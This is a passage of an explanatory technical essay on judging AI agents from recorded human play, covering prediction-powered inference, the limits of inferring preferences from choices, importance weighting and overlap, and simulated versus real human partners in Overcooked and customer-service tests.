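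Scripted tasks check success directly, but somebody has to define success in detail, including how high an agent must lift an object. They also cover few of the things people ask for, so an agent could do well on a lifting task without being able to speak.

The reported p-values imply that the first two correlations were calculated from about 19 agents. With that sample size, the 95% interval for 0.46 runs from roughly 0 to 0.75, so the exact figures are imprecise. The ordering still makes sense, because the measure that correlated best with live judgment was the one that still used people.

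The annotators made mistakes too. On reference clips with known answers, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. The team also reviewed 100 recordings that annotators had marked as failures, all showing people attempting the test scenarios. In 59, the player was at fault, and in the other 41 the problem was an annotation mistake, an overly strict annotator or an ambiguous answer. A model trained on such labels will learn some of the annotators' strictness along with their good judgment.

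### Correcting predictions with a few new judgments

**Prediction-powered inference** uses a small number of new human labels to correct a large number of predicted ones. It doesn't meet the condition of collecting no new judgments, but it produces an estimate whose error the developer can calculate.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the following formula for an average. The model $f$ predicts the answer for $N$ unlabelled cases $\tilde{X}_i$, and people supply the real answer $Y_i$ for $n$ other cases $X_i$:

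$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the model's average error on the cases people labelled, and subtracting it removes the bias.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would find a new parcel agent more human-like than last year's. A model trained on the archive predicts the winner of 4,000 pairs of clips and picks the new agent in 46% of them. People then judge 200 more pairs, drawn at random from the same source:

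| | People pick the new agent | People pick the old agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the new agent | 70 | 26 |
| Model picks the old agent | 10 | 94 |

The model agrees with people on 82% of these 200 pairs. It picks the new agent 96 times, while people pick it 80 times, so it overstates the new agent's win rate by 16/200, or 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is $0.46 - 0.08 = 0.38$.

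The interval allows for chance in both terms. The model's error is +1 in 26 pairs, −1 in 10 and 0 in the rest, which gives it a variance of $36/200 - 0.08^2 = 0.174$. The variance of the predictions is $0.46 \times 0.54 = 0.248$. The 95% interval is therefore

$$0.38 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.174}{200} + \frac{0.248}{4000}} = 0.38 \pm 0.06.$$

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision |
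|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 46% | 44.5% to 47.5% | – |
| 200 human labels only | 40% | 33% to 47% | 200 |
| Prediction-powered | 38% | 32% to 44% | 258 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 39% | 34% to 44% | 332 |

The predictions alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it probably misses the true value because it allows for chance and not for the model's bias. The correction accounts for this bias, but with 82% agreement, adding the 4,000 predictions narrows the interval only as much as 58 extra human labels would. If the model agreed with people on 95% of pairs, with its errors balanced between the two agents, the same 200 labels combined with the predictions would give an interval about as narrow as 770 human labels alone.

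The last row multiplies every prediction by a weight $\lambda$, here 0.6, so that an unreliable model has less influence. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula, which can be less precise than the human labels alone if the model is poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes how to choose the weight automatically and reports that the tuned version is essentially never worse than using a weight of 0 or 1.

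Savings in practice can be larger than in this example. For five question-answering systems in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), 129 to 185 human labels combined with predictions gave intervals as narrow as about 300 labels alone would have given.

The method makes few assumptions about the model, but people have to label a random sample of the pairs, not the easiest or most interesting ones. The model also must not have been trained on those labels, a condition that is met if it was trained only on the archive. A developer with no archive can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses the same small set of labels to train the model and correct it. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting half the labels aside for training.

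The formula also treats the 200 answers as independent. If five judges give 40 answers each, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and the evaluator should resample whole judges rather than individual answers, as with players who contribute many episodes.

The clips must be real rollouts from the simulator. *PERRY* (2025) explains that prediction-powered inference assumes real observations with missing labels, and that a different method is needed when the episodes are synthetic as well. Clips generated by a video model that predicts what the agent would do are synthetic episodes.

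The correction also applies to only one agent. The model overestimated this agent's wins by 8 points, but it might overestimate the next version's by 20, or underestimate them. Reusing the 8-point correction assumes that retraining didn't change anything the model misjudges, and checking this requires new labels for the new version.

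## What recorded choices cannot show about preferences and untried situations

A developer might use a log of play to infer what people prefer, to assess an agent in situations no player encountered, or to predict how people will get on with the agent. These inferences can be reasonable, but each depends on an assumption that nobody can check from the log alone.

### Four explanations for the same split

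At the fork, 50% of people take route 1, 30% route 2 and 20% route 3, and the natural conclusion is that people like route 1 best. The usual way to make this precise is to assume that people are noisily rational, so that they choose option $x$ with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{v(x)/T}}{\sum_y e^{v(y)/T}}$$

where $v(x)$ is the option's value to them and $T$ is the noise in their choices. With little noise, they almost always take the best option, and with a lot of noise they choose nearly at random. The shares of routes 1 and 2 then give

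$$v(1) - v(2) = T \ln\frac{0.50}{0.30} = 0.51\,T.$$

The log therefore determines the difference in value only if we already know the noise. At least four kinds of people would produce the same split:

| Explanation | Value of route 1 over route 2 | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| A mild preference and careful choices | 0.51 | 1 |
| A stronger preference and careless choices | 1.02 | 2 |
| No preference, only habit | 0 | – |
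| A dislike of route 1 and a tendency to choose what they dislike | −0.51 | −1 |

More data can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose one unit of value is a minute of walking, and route 2 becomes a minute quicker. Its share would rise from 30% to 54% among the careful choosers and to 41% among the careless ones, and would stay at 30% among the creatures of habit. But it would also rise to 54% among the people in the last row, who dislike saving time and choose what they dislike. They would behave like the careful choosers in every town we could build, so more data can't rule out this explanation. We reject it because we think it is absurd, which is a judgment about people that we bring to the data.

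### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone cannot determine their preferences. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's skills and biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and simply does what the person does.

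An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some useless explanations are hardly more complex than that. For example, the person might want nothing and follow a fixed rule, or might want exactly what they do at every moment.
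3. A sensible explanation is longer, because it also has to specify the strength of each of the person's biases.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish what people want from the opposite.

The third step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the other steps require a reasonable programming language. I find the fourth step the most damaging because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

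Preferences may still be knowable despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them will be enough to infer preferences.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

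The simplest assumption is that people choose what they want. Economists call preferences inferred this way "revealed", and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the assumption is often a good enough approximation. If the three routes differed only in length, few people would dispute that players prefer a short walk.

People can also be wrong about their options. Someone who takes the route past the docks may like the docks, or may not know that another route is open. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) therefore uses a person's moves in a small grid world to infer their preferences, false beliefs and bias towards immediate rewards together. It finds that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

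That method has to specify the possible biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt to learn them instead. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational person. It still assumes that people aren't too far from noisily rational, which excludes people who choose what they dislike.

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that treating irrational people as rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour. With a correct model, though, irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour would. At the fork, perfectly rational people with the same tastes would all take route 1, which would show only that route 1 is best. If we somehow knew that the noise was 1, the 50/30/20 split would also show that route 1 is 0.51 units better than route 2 and 0.92 units better than route 3.

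The other option is to use different evidence, such as asking people what they prefer. A preference label is also behaviour, and reading it as a preference assumes that people report what they really think. That is much easier to accept than the assumption that every step through the town was deliberate, but it isn't entirely safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

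An agent that exactly reproduces the 50/30/20 split matches all four kinds of people equally well. Its perfect score is good evidence that it chooses as people do at the fork, but not that people want what it does.

### When to copy people's mistakes

Whether an agent should copy human mistakes depends on its job. An agent that simulates the traffic around a car being tested should make the mistakes human drivers make, but an agent that drives the car should avoid them.

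Both cases arise in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used recorded games between people to build a model of a human cook, then trained an agent to work with that model.

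Human flaws were useful in the model of the human partner but a defect in the agent. A planning program that expected its partner to move optimally did badly with the model, largely because people move much more slowly than that. An agent that imitated people scored lower with the modelled partner than one trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with it. In some kitchens, the cooperatively trained agent and a real person outscored two people playing together.

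The model didn't cover the full range of human play because Carroll and colleagues discarded very poor games, roughly those where two people scored less than one could have alone. This makes it less suitable for checking whether the agent can cope with a really bad cook. The model also sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so the researchers made it act at random when that happened. Paired with a copy of itself, it usually scored about as well as average people in three kitchens and clearly worse in two others.

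Human mistakes have to be identified before they can be removed, though not before they can be copied. The points for soup help because they define success without any inference about what people want. In a task without such a score, deciding which human choices were mistakes means solving the full problem of separating people's goals from their errors.

### When one recorded episode decides the result

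Suppose now that the people who received the parcels rated each delivery from 1 to 5, and the developer wants to know what rating the agent would get. The simulator can run the agent but can't produce ratings. **Importance weighting** estimates the agent's average rating from the recorded episodes alone, by giving more weight to those that the agent would be more likely to produce. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) gives the standard weight for an episode:

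$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each factor is the agent's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the human's probability of taking it. If the human probabilities are unknown, the evaluator can estimate them from the log, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

This works well for a single decision. Agent B takes the three routes in 45%, 35% and 20% of episodes, so the weights are 0.90, 1.17 and 1.00. If deliveries by the three routes have average ratings of 4, 3 and 2, the overall average is 3.30 for people and an estimated 3.25 for B. The estimate assumes that recipients' ratings don't depend on who made the delivery.

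Over a longer episode, the factors multiply, and small differences become enormous. Say a walk has ten junctions. People turn left at each with probability 0.5 and the agent with probability 0.95, so every left turn multiplies the weight by 1.9 and every right turn by 0.1. Ten recorded walks might look like this:

| Left turns | Recorded episodes | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
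| 8 | 1 | 1.70 | 94.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.09 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 5 or fewer | 6 | under 0.0003 | under 0.1% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on one delivery. If its recipient was in a bad mood, the agent gets a bad rating, whatever the other nine recipients said. Even this delivery isn't typical of the agent, which turns left at least nine times in 91% of its walks, compared with about 1% of people's walks.

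A common warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes as the number of fully informative examples that the log provides. Here it is 1.1 out of ten.

Larger logs don't necessarily avoid this. Recent examples come from medicine, where researchers use hospital records to evaluate treatment rules that they can't simply try on patients. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients. The paper cites 10% as a common minimum. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.0 for one rule on 500 patients, because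 one patient had a weight of 499.9 when the average was 1.

Lee et al. base their main estimates on a fitted model of the outcomes instead. This avoids the extreme weights, but where the log contains few similar cases, the estimates depend on the fitted model.

### How much of the agent's behaviour the log covers

Importance weighting also requires **overlap**, which means that in every situation, people sometimes chose each action the agent takes there. The effective sample size can look perfect even when overlap fails completely.

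Suppose that in 40% of its episodes the agent cuts through a courtyard that no person entered, and that in the rest it splits among the three routes as people do. Every recorded episode then has the same weight, 0.6, and the effective sample size equals the full number of episodes. After rescaling the weights to average 1, the estimated rating is 3.30, the same as for people. But nobody knows how recipients would rate deliveries through the courtyard. The agent's average would be 2.38 if all of those deliveries got a 1 and 3.98 if they all got a 5, and the log cannot narrow that range. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) explains that the weights don't reveal where overlap fails, because the log contains practically no episodes from those situations.

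The average weight before rescaling can help reveal whether the agent does things people never do. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) lists an average close to 1 among its checks. In the courtyard example the average is 0.6, and the missing 0.4 is the share of the agent's episodes that people never produce. The average is less precise with few recordings. It was 0.18 for the ten walks, although people could in principle have turned left every time.

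With a simulator, the evaluator can measure the uncovered share directly:

1. Divide the people into two groups. For each situation the second group reached, find the distance to the nearest situation the first group reached.
2. Set a limit that includes 95% of the second group's situations.
3. Run the agent and count the situations beyond the limit. Also count the actions it takes within the limit that nobody in the first group took nearby.
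4. Report the share of time steps and the share of episodes affected, with the same figures for the second group.

The share of steps the agent spends in the courtyard and the share of episodes in which it goes there both matter. If it spends 30 of 200 steps there in 40% of episodes, only 6% of its steps are in the courtyard. But according to *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026), where a strategy calls for an action that nobody took, estimates are unreliable for every trajectory that passes through that region. Here that is 40% of episodes, and compounding error can carry the agent further from the log after it leaves the courtyard.

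The records still allow some comparison at the courtyard entrance. People stood there and walked past, so an agent that goes in differs measurably from them.

The best argument for predicting choices in untried places is that they often resemble places people have tried. A model fitted to human choices in other courtyards might predict fairly well what people would do in a courtyard that no one in the records entered. The evaluator can test such a model by leaving one district out of the training data and predicting what people did there. A good result makes the prediction for the unentered courtyard more credible, but people may have avoided that courtyard for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere, such as a dog.

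### Partners who adapt

In a shared task, people respond to the agent, and a recording of two people doesn't show how either would respond to a machine. The usual solution is a simulated partner that can at least react to what the agent does, such as the modelled cook in the game Overcooked.

Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens. They divided the games in two, fitted a separate model to each half, and used one model to train an agent and the other as its test partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a varied population of agents.

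The agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with the human model, where they struggled to match even plain imitation. The agent trained with the human model did far better.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Across all kitchens, its lead over the other two agents was statistically significant, but smaller than it had been with the modelled partner.

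Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the agents trained without human data kept carrying soup along a particular path, even when someone was standing in it. People learned to get out of the way, but the simulated partner did not learn at all. In this study, testing with the simulated partner identified the best agent but overstated its advantage.

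### Whether simulated partners predict results with real ones

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared whole rankings of five training methods, tested in two Overcooked kitchens with real people and with three kinds of simulated partner. One kind imitated recorded people, another consisted of agents trained by self-play, and the third, their own design, was a varied set of agents rewarded for particular habits. The table gives the rank correlation between the results for each kind of simulated partner and the results for real people. Self-play training came last in every test, so I have also calculated the correlations without it.

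| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Without self-play | Counter Circuit | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with varied habits | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Models of recorded people | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The models of recorded people were good at identifying the worst method, but in Counter Circuit they helped little in ranking the other four. Carroll and colleagues had already found that their model imitated people poorly in that kitchen. The agents with varied habits did best, though four or five methods in two kitchens are too few to show that this holds elsewhere.

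Newer Overcooked studies mostly check whether the method that does best with simulated partners also does best with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that their new method came first with other agents, with models of recorded people, and with 73 real people in two kitchens. The method in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) also led with modelled partners, and it beat the rival method HiPT by 22% to 47% with real people. These results are encouraging, but a test that identifies a clear winner can still misrank close competitors. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) treats it as an open question whether rankings from tests between agents hold with people, and outlines a planned study to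 find out.

Outside Overcooked, many simulated partners are language models acting as users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, all handled by the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job too easy because they gave all the details at once and rarely complained.

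The error varies, so a developer can't correct it by subtracting a constant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated user. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were also less accurate for some groups of people, including speakers of Indian English.

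Comparisons between agents may be more reliable than absolute scores. In a cooking simulator, the automatic measure from *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) agreed with people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between assistants, even though its simulated users talked to the assistants much more often than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking changes.

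A developer with records of people playing with earlier agents can do part of this check without recruiting anyone, by running those agents with the simulated partner and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from the recorded games. If the rankings differ, the simulated partner is unreliable for evaluating the next agent. If they match, the partner is more credible for similar agents, but people may still react to a new agent in ways they didn't react to the old ones.
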